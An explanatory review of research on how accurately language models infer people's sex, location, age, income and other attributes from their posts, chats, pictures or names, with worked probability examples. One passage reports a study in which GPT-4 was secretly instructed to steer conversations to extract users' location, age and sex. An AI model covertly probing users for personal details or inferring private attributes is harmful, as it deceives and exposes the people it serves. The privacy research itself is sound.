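Many studies score an attribute only for people whose text seems to reveal it. The published rate therefore measures only how often the model is right when the text appears to contain evidence.

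In a hypothetical forum of 1,000 users, 50 write something that reveals their birthplace. Annotators label those 50, and the model gets 45 right, or 90%. Age is easier to find, so annotators label it for 800 users, and the model gets 640 right, or 80%. By these rates, birthplace seems to be the more exposed attribute.

The rate for everyone depends on three numbers:

r × a + (1 − r) × g

The overall recovery rate is r × a + (1 − r) × g, where r is the share of people whose text reveals the attribute, a is the accuracy for those people, and g is the accuracy of guesses about everyone else. If guesses are right 2% of the time for birthplace, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.4%. If they are right 19% of the time for age, the overall rate is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.19, or 67.8%. Age then has the higher overall rate by more than 60 points, although accuracy among people whose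 text reveals the attribute is higher for birthplace (90%) than for age (80%).

The best-known results come from data in which most labels are missing. Staab and colleagues used 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, so 4,160 labels were possible. The annotators assigned 1,184 and scored the 1,066 of which they were at least "quite certain". These include 279 labels for sex but only 41 for birthplace and 40 for income. GPT-4's 92.7% accuracy for birthplace therefore means that it got 38 right, which is 7% of the profiles. It may have been able to guess some of the other 479 birthplaces, but nobody knows the true values.

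The people in SynthPAI are invented, so every true value is known, but the dataset keeps only 1,110 of the 2,400 possible labels, 36 of them for birthplace. A human reader had to be able to infer each label from the comments, and the label had to match the invented profile. The second condition removes cases in which the comments led the reader to the wrong answer. Those cases are also the most likely to mislead a model, so the remaining set is probably easier than the full one.

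Selection can also lower a model's score. The annotators of the Reddit profiles could see which forum each comment came from, but the models could not, and 51 of the labels depended on that information. A model also gets no credit for using a clue that every annotator missed.

Wang and colleagues report both kinds of rate for 240 simulated conversations about mental health. The model inferred the user's sex in 61 of them and was right every time. It inferred mental health conditions in 234 and was right in 94.9% of those. But it correctly identified sex in only 25% of all conversations, against 93% for mental health conditions. If it had guessed the sex of the other 179 users by tossing a coin, it would have been right in about 63% of all conversations. The model's score for sex can therefore be 100%, 63% or 25%, depending on whether the conversations without an answer are excluded, filled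 in with guesses or counted as wrong.

The share of people who reveal an attribute also varies with the setting. In real counselling transcripts, the same model found enough evidence to infer the client's sex 86% of the time. A rate for all users of one service is therefore a poor guide to the rate for users of another.

### What to check before comparing two rates

- Did the model do the same task for both attributes, with the same kind of text?
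- What is the base rate among the people scored, under the same tolerance and number of guesses?
- How close did an answer have to be, and who or what judged it?
- Did "unknown" count as wrong, or did the researchers leave it out?
- How many people did they score for each attribute, out of how many, and how did they choose them?
- If one value is rare or sensitive, how accurate was the model for the people who have it?

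## Which attributes can be inferred from what a person writes?

Ordinary writing contains many clues to some attributes and few to others. People who post online often reveal their sex or city without meaning to, but they seldom reveal their income. According to the explanation from context, this is why language models recover sex and location more reliably than income. The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments in which researchers add clues to a text or remove them, then check whether the recovery rate rises or falls accordingly.

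### How remarks narrow down a city but not a salary

Staab and colleagues wrote an example comment about commuting, closely modelled on real ones, that reveals a city without naming it. The writer travels near Stanley Park, saves money with a "1 zone faresaver" and mentions that fares depend on the time of day. Many cities charge more at busy times, but Vancouver, Liverpool and Blackpool are among the few places with a Stanley Park, and FareSaver was the name of a discounted ticket in Vancouver.

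Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a remark is worth:

P(value | remark) = P(value) × P(remark | value) / P(remark)

Suppose that, after reading about the park, a model gives Vancouver and Liverpool a probability of 40% each and Blackpool 20%. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 people in Vancouver would mention a faresaver, but only 1 in 1,000,000 in the two English places. The probability of Vancouver then becomes

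(0.4 × 0.001) / (0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.000001)

or about 99.9%. A language model may not carry out this calculation, but the formula shows what makes a remark informative. People with one value must be much more likely to write it than people with another.

Hannah Tattersall's salary is harder to infer. Suppose it is either £25,000 or £29,000, with equal probability. She writes that her rent has gone up, that she takes a packed lunch to work and that she has booked a weekend in Lisbon. If 3% of people on each salary would mention a packed lunch, the remark multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and the odds stay at 50:50. The same goes for the rent and the trip, which she might be paying for from savings or with a partner's help. A hundred more posts like these would not change the odds. Her job as a dental nurse does suggest a range, but only because the model has learned roughly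 what dental nurses earn.

Wide income bands are easier to infer, because people on very different incomes write different things. Khan and colleagues describe an invented user whose posts mention budgeting, part-time work and studying. GPT-4o inferred a low income from these posts. When the researchers deleted the posts it had cited as evidence, its answer changed to a medium income. When they instead deleted the same number of posts at random, its answer stayed low.

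### Eight attributes of Reddit users

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of such inferences in 2023. They used 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had written between 2012 and early 2016, on 381 forums chosen as likely to contain personal details. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labelling eight attributes. They rated, from 1 to 5, how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to infer. Nine language models then read each user's comments and gave up to three guesses per attribute.

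GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess matched 97.8% of the labels for sex and 62.5% of those for income. It probably had not memorized the comments during training. The researchers gave the models they could test the opening of each of the 720 longest comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced only a few well-known jokes, web addresses and quotations.

The attributes differ more than the accuracies suggest, because so few users gave clues to their income. Of all 520 users, GPT-4 correctly inferred the sex of just over half, the location of 38%, the age of 18% and the income of 5%. It therefore got sex right for about eleven times as many users as income. Most of that gap arises because seven times as many users gave away their sex as their income. Among the labelled users, GPT-4 was only 1.6 times as accurate for sex as for income.

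These shares also depend on the choice of forums. A forum about personal finance, for instance, would contain more about income.

Staab and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4 could infer sex from the tweets of users who had not been selected for revealing personal information. They gave it 100 tweets from each of 1,900 Twitter users in the data for a 2018 author-profiling competition, in which half the users are women. GPT-4 identified the sex of 90.2% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The best specialised system in the competition had reached 82.2% on a comparable set. Most people's tweets evidently contain clues to their sex, even if no single tweet is conclusive.

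Some of those clues are little more than stereotypes. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a writer who buys karak, a spiced milk tea, and snacks after sitting in traffic near an "Industrial Area". They infer from the place and the price that the writer lives in Qatar, and from a memory of coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games that the writer is about 28 to 33. They also infer that the writer is a man, because roadside tea stops are more common among men there. That guess may often be right, but it would be wrong for women who make the same stops.

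### The same attributes in later tests

The table shows top-1 rates from the 2023 results and four later tests. The numbers in brackets are counts of labels in the first column of results and of inferences in the last. The tests use different texts and scoring rules, so comparing attributes within a column is safer than comparing across a row.

| Attribute | Staab and colleagues, 2023: GPT-4, 520 Reddit users | Yukhymenko and colleagues, 2024: GPT-4, 300 invented users | Khan and colleagues, 2026: GPT-4o, 208 Reddit users | Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026: mean of ten open models, 525 invented exchanges | Wang and colleagues, 2026: GPT-5.4, 240 simulated chats |
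|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% (279) | 92.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 100% (61) |
| Birthplace | 92.7% (41) | 88.0% | – | – | – |
| Relationship status | 91.5% (165) | 79.2% | – | – | 93.5% (107) |
| Location | 86.2% (232) | 80.0% | – | – | – |
| Age | 78.3% (120) | 69.4% | 80.8% | 38.9% | 86.7% (113) |
| Occupation | 71.6% (74) | 73.9% | – | – | 64.8% (108) |
| Education | 67.8% (115) | 73.0% | – | – | 58.2% (67) |
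| Income | 62.5% (40) | 66.7% | – | – | 37.5% (8) |

Sex comes first in every column, and income comes last wherever it appears. The order in between is less stable.

Yukhymenko and colleagues built their data set, SynthPAI, to repeat the Reddit test without using real people's posts. They had language models play invented people in 103 discussion threads and told the models to write in character without stating the characters' personal attributes outright. Forty volunteers who tried to tell the resulting comments from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

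GPT-4 was less accurate on the synthetic users than on the real Reddit users by 12.3 points for relationship status, 8.9 for age and 6.2 for location. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the general decline to a lack of plain statements about these attributes, since real users sometimes give their location, age and income in a single post. But accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points for occupation, income and education, which does not fit that explanation. The rise for income may be chance, because two more correct answers among the 40 real users would have cancelled it out.

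Accuracy varies more for age than for any other attribute in the table, from 38.9% to 86.7%. The lowest figure comes from Makhlouf and colleagues, who tested ten openly available models on short invented exchanges of one question and one answer. They say the rate is low because there are many possible ages and the clues are ambiguous. The number of possible ages cannot be the whole reason, because the same exchanges covered cities and occupations, which have far more possible values. Age still had the lowest average of all, even though a guess within five years counted as correct.

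A shortage of clues is a more plausible reason. One answer in a chat may contain a single hint about age, whereas a long comment history can mention a school year, a first job and a grandchild. Accuracy also depends on the model. The ten models ranged from 37% to 73% overall, while GPT-4 had scored 73.7% on the same 525 exchanges in 2023.

Models do better still if they can choose which attributes to report. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a team of GPT-4 agents read the histories of 250 Reddit users and listed whatever personal facts they could find. The agents found an average of 86 attributes per user. These included height, which one man gave away by worrying that he would not fit into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car. The agents rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and 98% of their inferences got a 4 or 5. Two of the researchers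 checked a random sample of 1,000 and judged every inference in that group correct.

That result does not show that the agents could infer every kind of attribute, because they could skip any attribute that a user had left no clue about. A test with a fixed list counts a skipped attribute as a failure. The researchers also had no independent record of the truth about these pseudonymous users, so they could only judge whether each inference followed from the posts.

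### What people give away to chatbots

The subject of a conversation affects which clues it contains. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with simulated conversations about mental health. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played users whose profiles came from a US health survey, and was told to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot, then read each finished conversation without seeing the profile and tried to infer 21 attributes.

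For the nine health attributes, the model's first inference was right 74.6% of the time, and one of its three inferences was right 95.3% of the time. For the twelve demographic and economic attributes, the rates were 80.4% and 92.3%. According to Wang and colleagues, the first inference is right less often for health because users tend to state their age or marital status plainly but hedge about their mental health, so the model has to interpret what they mean.

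This is plausible, but they did not check it by sorting the inferences into stated and hedged ones. The two groups are only 6 points apart on the first inference, while attributes within each group differ by much more. Among the health attributes, the rate is 94.9% for diagnosed conditions and 39.6% for how often the person gets emotional support. Among the demographic ones, it is 93.5% for marital status and 58.2% for education. The 95.3% is a weak measure of skill, partly because it includes the distress questionnaire, which has only three possible results.

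The groups differ far more in how often GPT-5.4 made an inference than in how accurate its inferences were. Across all the conversations, it made one for 67% of the health attributes but only 25% of the demographic ones. As a result, its first answer was correct for an average of 50% of the health attributes and 22% of the demographic ones. Someone who talks to a chatbot about feeling low therefore exposes more about their health than about their job or education, even though the model's inferences about health are slightly less accurate.

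In real counselling transcripts, GPT-5.4 found clues to the client's age 88% of the time, compared with 47% in simulated conversations. It found clues to the client's level of depression 27% of the time in the real transcripts and 86% in the simulated ones. Longer conversations contained slightly more clues, but length explained only about 4% of the variation in the simulated ones.

A chatbot can also steer a conversation towards clues about its user. Staab and colleagues simulated this in 2023 by giving GPT-4 a hidden instruction to find out its user's location, age and sex. The users were also simulated, with instructions not to reveal any of these. Over 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot inferred sex correctly in 67.9%, location in 60.3% and age in 49.6%. The rate for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. All three rates are well below those for the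 Reddit comments, as one would expect when users are trying to hide the answers.

*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki, September 2026) is a small study of real users. The participants were 15 Japanese people who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months. They asked it to describe them from their conversations, then rated each inference from 1 (not correct) to 6 (correct). With GPT-5.2 Thinking, 90% of the inferences about the languages they used got a 5 or 6, compared with 67% for current residence and 45% for family composition.

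The explanation from context predicts this order, because every message shows which language a person writes in, while a user may never mention a brother or a daughter. But the figures are users' opinions of a few answers. ChatGPT sometimes replied that an attribute was not applicable, so the figures correspond to 9 out of 10 inferences for languages, 8 out of 12 for residence and 5 out of 11 for family. The gaps between attributes would change considerably if two participants had rated their answers differently.

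ChatGPT gave no place of origin for 7 of the 15 people and no gender for 6, but it described everyone's personality and values. That doesn't mean personality is easier to infer, because many descriptions of someone's personality could seem about right to them, whereas their place of origin is a matter of record.

### Adding pictures to the text

The best way to test the explanation is to keep the people and attributes the same and change only the evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* with PRISM, a collection of more than 500 fictional social media users. Language models wrote the users' posts, and an image generator illustrated them. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, inferred 12 attributes, once from the text alone and once from the text and pictures.

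GPT-4o and a version of Qwen scored each answer, including GPT-4o's own, from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores over the six models, not percentages of correct answers.

| Attribute | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.5 | 92.9 |
| Age | 7.2 | 44.0 |
| Appearance | 4.4 | 28.5 |
| Occupation | 59.2 | 72.2 |
| Location | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 |

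Scores rose most for attributes visible in a photograph of a person. The score for sex rose by 74 points, although sex had the same two or three possible values in both conditions and the invented users were equally absent from the models' training data. Neither the form of the attribute nor memorisation can therefore explain the rise. In the text-only condition, sex also scored far below occupation and hobbies, which have many more possible values but which people often mention in their posts.

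Scores for income stayed near zero in both conditions. A picture of a holiday or a restaurant may suggest that someone has money, but it rarely shows how much they earn. Twenty computer science students did no better when they studied some of the same profiles, including the pictures. They scored 100 for sex and 0 for income.

Some of the rise in the score for sex probably comes from models that started to answer once they saw a face. A model that always answered "female" would have scored about 50 if half the users were women, so an average of 18.5 from text alone suggests that the models often gave no usable answer. The condition with pictures also had an extra step, in which a separate model analysed the images before another combined all the findings. Li and colleagues did not test that step without new evidence, but it is hard to see how it could have raised the score for sex by 74 points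 while leaving the score for location unchanged.

How much the same pictures helped also depended on the model. For age, Gemini's score rose from 4.7 to 66.0, while GPT-4o's rose only from 13.1 to 15.6. GPT-4o may have been worse at judging ages from faces, or it may have refused more often.

### How much of this is reading back?

In some cases in these studies, users stated the attribute outright, so the model didn't need to infer it. In one example from Staab and colleagues, a user calls himself an entrepreneur, and the correct answer for his occupation is "entrepreneur". If such cases were common, a high recovery rate might show only that people state an attribute openly and the model can repeat it.

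The difficulty ratings help separate the two. At level 1, the text more or less states the value. In a level 2 example, a user remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at age six, so the reader has to do some arithmetic. In a level 3 example, the user was "in first grade" instead, so the reader also has to know how old first-graders are. At levels 4 and 5, the annotators could use a search engine. One level 5 example, where the answer is Athens, describes a baptism by immersion and some ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum.

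Only 26% of the 1,184 labels were at level 1, and the share varied between attributes. Users had stated their occupation in 57% of the cases that the annotators labelled, but their sex in only 15%. If GPT-4 were more accurate on some attributes because it was repeating what users had stated, it should have done better on occupation than on sex, but it scored 71.6% for occupation and 97.8% for sex.

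Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks. The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy before and after, for the five attributes the tool was meant to protect: location, age, occupation, birthplace and income.

| Difficulty | Labels | Original comments | Anonymised comments |
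|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

On the original comments, GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate at level 1, where the user had stated the value, than at levels 2 to 4, where it had to work the value out. Anonymisation halved accuracy at level 1, where it removed those statements, and reduced it less at levels 2 and 3. The larger drop at level 4 is consistent with the tool also removing the kind of clue found there, such as the name of a local event.

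Across all five levels, the number of correct answers fell from 410 to 274, so about a third of GPT-4's correct answers on these attributes depended on words that the tool could find and delete. In some of those cases GPT-4 was repeating what the writer had plainly stated, and in the rest it was using named clues such as Stanley Park. The tool may have missed some plain statements, so GPT-4 could still be repeating them in a few of the remaining 274 answers.

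The difficulty ratings measure how hard an inference was for a human reader, who may have to look up a bus ticket whose name a model has already learned. They also cover only the attributes that a human managed to infer. Accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty in the 525 invented exchanges, where the model had only a single answer to work from and couldn't make up for a missed clue. GPT-4 scored 94.7% at level 1 and 64.7% at level 5 in these exchanges.

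Another way to meet the objection is to delete the plain statements before the test. Khan and colleagues did this with 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users, whose age and sex they knew from tags beside the users' names. They removed the comments that a filter flagged as stating either attribute. Their method still inferred age correctly for 80.8% of the users and sex for 88.5%. Giving GPT-4o each user's whole history at once worked better, with 92.1% for the two attributes together, although seven of the histories were too long for it.

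Models can sometimes infer a sensitive attribute from messages that never name it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants notes that pointed to a sensitive attribute of their user, such as diabetes, a religion or financial distress. The assistants then wrote routine messages, for example to book a hotel, and another model guessed the attribute from each message. When instructed to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never used an attribute's name or any of its listed synonyms. Even so, the guesser's first answer was right for at least one of five messages in 21.0% of cases, after subtracting its success rate with messages from assistants that had not seen the notes. A request for low-salt food can point to high blood pressure, and one for a fridge to store medication can point to diabetes. The 21.0% is an average over ten attributes, so it does not show which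 are easiest to infer.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether their model's inferences depended on the clues it cited. It cited about 3% of a typical user's posts. Given only those posts, GPT-4o inferred the attribute correctly in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. GPT-4o must usually have declined to answer from the random posts, since guessing only users' sex would have scored higher than 7.5%.

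They then took 30 users whose attributes the model had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran the inference again. The model was still right in 73.3% of cases, against 88.3% after deleting random posts. The cited clues mattered, but in most cases the remaining posts contained others that led to the same answer. In the same experiment on SynthPAI, deleting the cited posts reduced accuracy most for location, birthplace, income and sex. It reduced accuracy less for education and relationship status, perhaps because people who mention a degree or a husband once tend to mention them again.

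## What does a model say about a person when given only a name?

Given only the name of an ordinary person, a model usually gets the person's sex and native language right but their occupation and date of birth wrong. For famous people, it often gets all four right. The gap helps distinguish stored facts from guesses based on the name, although the main study scored the two groups differently.

### Subtracting what the name suggests

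*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a test meant to remove the clues in a person's name. It covers 243 attributes from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and has more than 5,000 sentence templates, such as one for where a person was born. For each person, the test fills in the templates with the true value and 100 false ones, then measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence.

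It then repeats the measurement with misspelt versions of the name. At the setting Staufer used, the score for a value simplifies to

ln P(value | real name) − average of ln P(value | similar name)

Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0.95 for Hannah Tattersall and 0.93 for "Hennah Tettersall". The score is ln(0.95 / 0.93), or 0.02, because the misspelt name suggests a woman almost as strongly. If the model gives a footballer's true birthplace a probability of 0.4 for the real name and 0.001 for similar names, the score is ln(0.4 / 0.001), or 6.0. A fact counts as memorised if the true value scores higher than all the false ones.

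Staufer tested five attributes on 200 people from Wikidata, half well known and half less so. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. These rates are low partly because the scoring required the model to succeed across different wordings. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people was above 80%.

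The rate for sex was low in this test, and it fell almost to zero in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Staufer suggests that the developers may have added safety restrictions for this attribute. The subtraction is another likely reason, since it removes most of what a first name reveals about sex.

### Testing commercial models

Staufer and Morehouse adapted WikiMem for commercial models, where outsiders can't measure the probability of an arbitrary sentence. Their version has the model complete the last word of an unfinished sentence about the person. Each attribute has up to five wordings, and each wording ends with the first two characters of a possible value. Each wording is used once with the true value's characters and 20 times with random ones, which makes about 105 sentences per attribute.

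The program ranks the model's answers by how often they occur and, when available, their probabilities. It also corrects for the answers the model gives when "this person" replaces the name. But it no longer subtracts the answers for similar names, so clues in the name count in full. This probably explains why sex is near the bottom in WikiMem and at the top here.

Each answer comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is high when one answer dominates and low when many answers are about equally strong. GPT-4o's confidence was mostly close to 1 for 100 famous people and around 0.2 to 0.3 for 100 invented names. For ordinary people, it was sometimes high and sometimes low.

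The two characters from the true value are a hint, and for some attributes they reveal the whole answer, such as a weight of 75 kilos, a blood type of O+ or a family of two children. Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random beginnings from 0 to 50, and the share of facts counted as memorised barely changed, from 53.0% to 54.1%. But every version included the true beginning, so this check can't show how much the hint helped.

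### Famous people and ordinary people

The ordinary people were 303 residents of 19 EU countries, recruited through a paid survey site. Each entered their own name, chose three of the 50 attributes, typed in the true values and then judged GPT-4o's answers. They marked 45% of its top answers as correct.

The table compares the participants' verdicts with GPT-4o's results for the famous people. The first column of figures is precision, the share of the model's selected answers that matched the record under an automatic rule. The second is the share of top answers that participants marked as correct, with the counts in brackets.

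| Attribute | Famous people | EU residents |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99% | 94% (101 of 107) |
| Native language | 92% | 77% (43 of 56) |
| Eye colour | 92% | 72% (39 of 54) |
| Citizenship | 89% | 62% (18 of 29) |
| Sexual orientation | 88% | 84% (51 of 61) |
| Date of birth | 83% | 4% (2 of 45) |
| Spouse's name | 75% | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Place of birth | 70% | 38% (15 of 39) |
| Mother's name | 62% | 10% (1 of 10) |
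| Occupation | 61% | 7% (2 of 30) |
| Height | 34% | 0% (0 of 47) |
| Weight | 29% | 24% (10 of 41) |
| Step-parent's name | 11% | – |
| Net worth | 1% | 0% (0 of 3) |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for three of the residents' attributes: 82.9% for sexual orientation, 77.8% for native language and 74.3% for eye colour. It also says that the large commercial models' precision for famous people is above 0.9 for date of birth and often below 0.1 for step-parents. In the detailed results, the five commercial models range from 0.77 to 0.93 for date of birth and from 0.08 to 0.33 for step-parents. Native language (0.91 to 0.94) and net worth (0.00 to 0.08) are better examples of precision above 0.9 and below 0.1.

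Sex ranks first for both famous people and residents, probably because a first name usually reveals it. Date of birth ranks ninth of the 50 attributes for famous people, probably because celebrities' birthdays appear on many web pages. For residents, it ranks third from the bottom among the 26 attributes that participants tested at least ten times. A first name doesn't usually reveal a birthday, and Staufer and Morehouse put the chance of guessing a full date at less than 1 in 35,000, based on the roughly 35,000 days in a century.

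However, the 83% for famous people probably overstates how often GPT-4o gave the full date of birth. The models often shortened dates to their first part, and the automatic rule accepts an answer if all its words of three or more characters appear in the record, so a bare year could pass. Recall, the share of recorded values that the answers covered, is also listed as 0 for date of birth in all eight models. It should be high if the models were giving full dates.

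Other results suggest that the scoring rule is too lenient with numbers. Grok-3 has a precision of 0.91 for famous people's telephone numbers, which is hard to believe. Qwen3 4B, one of the two weakest models overall, scores 0.73 for date of birth but only 0.30 for sex. A participant who saw only a year, or the first two digits of a date, would probably have marked the answer wrong. The fall from 83% to 4% therefore reflects changes in both the scoring and the people.

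Occupation is better evidence because its values are words. GPT-4o's rate for occupation drops from 61% for famous people to 7% for residents, and the rates for the names of spouses and mothers show similar drops in much smaller samples. These details can rarely be guessed from a person's name. The hint doesn't explain the drops either, since both groups' sentences included it. Models' answers to Wang and Song's direct questions also suggest that they store celebrities' ages, if not their exact birthdays.

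The zero for height may be due to a format problem. For someone who is 178 centimetres tall, the hint "17" leaves ten possible heights, so random guesses consistent with it would be right about 10% of the time, or in four or five of the 47 cases. Weight may have done better than height only because two digits are often the complete answer. The paper lists weight among the three least accurate attributes, along with height and date of birth, but in its table occupation, field of work and handedness score well below weight.

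### Does the model just give the commonest answer?

Staufer and Morehouse found that GPT-4o's accuracy stayed relatively high for the less common values of sex, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour. If the model had always guessed the most common value, such as "brown" for eye colour, it would have been wrong about every participant with blue eyes.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o gave everyone the same answer, but it could still have guessed from the name. People with Swedish names are more likely to have blue eyes than people with Portuguese names, so a model could vary its answers sensibly without any record of the person. The check was also exploratory, and only 54 answers concerned eye colour.

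The hint is also a problem. If a participant has blue eyes, five of the sentences end in "bl", and "blue" is the obvious way to complete them. The random beginnings don't offset this, because each contains at least one vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can only come from the true value. Researchers would need to repeat the test without the hint to find out how much GPT-4o relied on it.

For sexual orientation, GPT-4o's 84% would be below the base rate if nine in ten of the people who tested this attribute were heterosexual.

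### Does it help if the information is online?

Participants also reported whether they had seen each detail online or posted it there themselves. GPT-4o was correct on 60.8% of those they had seen or posted and 32.2% of the rest. Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that guessing does not fully explain the model's accuracy.

About half of that gap comes from which attributes people put online. Participants said that their sex was online in 87% of cases, but their height in only 19%, and sex is much easier to guess from a name than height is. Even if being online made no difference to the accuracy for any single attribute, the mix of attributes in the published table would give about 54% accuracy for details that were online and 39% for the others. That would be a gap of 15 points, compared with the actual gap of 29.

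The remaining 14 points may reflect memorisation, but a detail being online was clearly not enough for GPT-4o to recall it. Participants reported that their occupation was online in 25 of 30 cases, and GPT-4o got two of the 30 right. For date of birth, they reported that 22 of 45 were online, and it got two of the 45 right. A detail that appears on only one profile page may be too rare for a model to memorise. Researchers can test this properly only by controlling how often a detail appears in the training data.

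The results for rare names are evidence against memorisation. If GPT-4o were retrieving facts about individuals, it should have done better for people with rare names, whom it could not confuse with anyone else. It was right 45.6% of the time for participants who called their name rare and 50.0% for those who called it common.

### Names as clues

Accuracy did depend on whether the name pointed to a country or culture. GPT-4o was right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought others could infer their background from their name, and 28.4% for those who thought others could not. A Polish-sounding name suggests a native language, a citizenship and a birthplace, and makes some hair and eye colours more likely.

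These two figures combine all the attributes. People in the two groups may have chosen different attributes, so the gap could be partly due to selection, as with the details that were online. But the explanation still fits the order in the table, where the top attributes for residents are mostly ones that a first name or surname suggests.

Models also respond to names when nobody asks them to infer anything. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about a person and changed only the person's name, using 40 names that people strongly associate with a race and gender. The advice was systematically less favourable for names associated with women and racial minorities, and least favourable for names associated with Black women. This shows that names alter a model's output, but not that a model can state a person's ethnicity correctly.

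A single correct answer, on its own, still can't show whether the model memorised the fact or guessed it. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the same study, adds that a model may also combine several indirect identifiers from its training data.

### How the guesses go wrong

When models have neither a stored fact nor a useful clue, many of them return a stock answer. These answers included "ambidextrous" for handedness, "+1" for telephone numbers, "male" for sex, "blonde" for hair colour and "bisexual" for sexual orientation. Some of these are odd; few people are ambidextrous, for example. The correction for "this person" may be partly responsible, because it reduces the weight of answers the model would give about anyone. That could remove "right-handed" and leave a rarer answer at the top.

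Models also err by relying too heavily on what is true of most people. When asked how many people someone had killed, they answered "0" in about 80% of cases. That answer is likely to be right for the residents, and GPT-4o was right for seven of the eight who tested it, but some of the famous people had killed someone.

Models also infer too much from names. A man with an Italian surname may have been born in Toronto and speak only English, but a model that relies on the surname will get his native language, citizenship and birthplace wrong.

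These errors can occur even when a model's confidence score is high. For the net worth of famous people, GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.85, but its precision was 0.01.

Some apparent errors are correct answers that the automatic rule rejected. GPT-5 gave "doctorate" as the academic degree of the American diplomat Susan Rice, and was marked wrong because the record had "Doctor of Philosophy". Grok-3 gave the German president Frank-Walter Steinmeier's place of work as Schloss Bellevue, his official residence in Berlin, but the record had only "Berlin". The rule was too strict with some words and probably too lenient with numbers, which affects the ranking of attributes for famous people.

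### What the participants chose to test

The residents' overall rate of 45% depends on which attributes they chose. Sex was the attribute they chose most often, and without it the rate falls to about 40%. Staufer and Morehouse also report that GPT-4o reached at least 60% on 11 of the 50 attributes. Those 11 include the number of people killed and awards received, and the result for awards received is based on three answers.

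Participants rarely tested the attributes that people worry about most. In an earlier survey of 155 EU residents, respondents were most concerned that a model might produce their telephone number, home or medical condition. Only four of the 303 participants tested their telephone number, and nine tested a medical condition. GPT-4o got none of these right, but with so few cases the true success rates could be well above zero. The participants were also mostly young and male, and the sample may have over-represented people comfortable sharing personal information.

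A less formal test found much more exposure. Sherman (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describes the technology site Futurism's experiment with the chatbot Grok. Reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok reportedly returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four others.

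By comparison, GPT-4o was right about the residence of 7 of the 24 participants who tested it, but residence usually means a town or country, which is far easier to guess than a street and house number. Grok may have found the addresses on the web instead of producing them from its weights. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots increasingly combine a model with live searches, so the answer to the same question can depend on which pages the search returns.

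## Does frequency in the training data explain the differences?

Frequency explains only some of the differences. Models are more likely to memorise a fact that appears many times in their training data, which is probably why they recover much more about celebrities than about ordinary people. But in experiments where every fact about a person appears equally often, models still recover some attributes more reliably than others.

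### Three kinds of frequency

*Fact frequency* is how often a fact about a particular person appears in the training data. For example, Hannah Tattersall's employer might appear on forty web pages and her telephone number on one. If each appeared on only one page, fact frequency would not explain any difference in how reliably a model recovers them.

*Value frequency* is how often a value appears in the training data, regardless of whom it describes. "London" follows the words "lives in" far more often than "Headingley" does, so a model that has to guess where people live will be right about many Londoners and wrong about nearly everyone in Headingley.

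*Attribute frequency* is how often people write about an attribute. The web gives many people's jobs but very few people's blood types. Suppose 30% of people have their job online and 1% have their blood type online. A model that memorised every fact it saw would recover 30% of the jobs and 1% of the blood types without guessing, so this gap would not show that jobs are easier to memorise. For someone whose job and blood type each appear on one page, attribute frequency predicts a difference only if seeing many other people's jobs helps a model store a new one.

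### How repetition affects memorisation

The standard source for the link between repetition and memorisation is *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Earlier researchers had seen signs of the link, but Carlini and colleagues measured it systematically. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages that appeared from 2 to about 900 times in the models' 825 GB of training text. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage, and counted the passage as memorised only if the model's continuation matched those tokens exactly.

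The share of passages memorised rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the duplication count:

share memorised ≈ a + b × log(duplication count)

Here a and b are constants for a given model. Going from 5 copies to 50 therefore adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times. The share of passages reproduced also rose logarithmically with model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in size added about 19 points, and the largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

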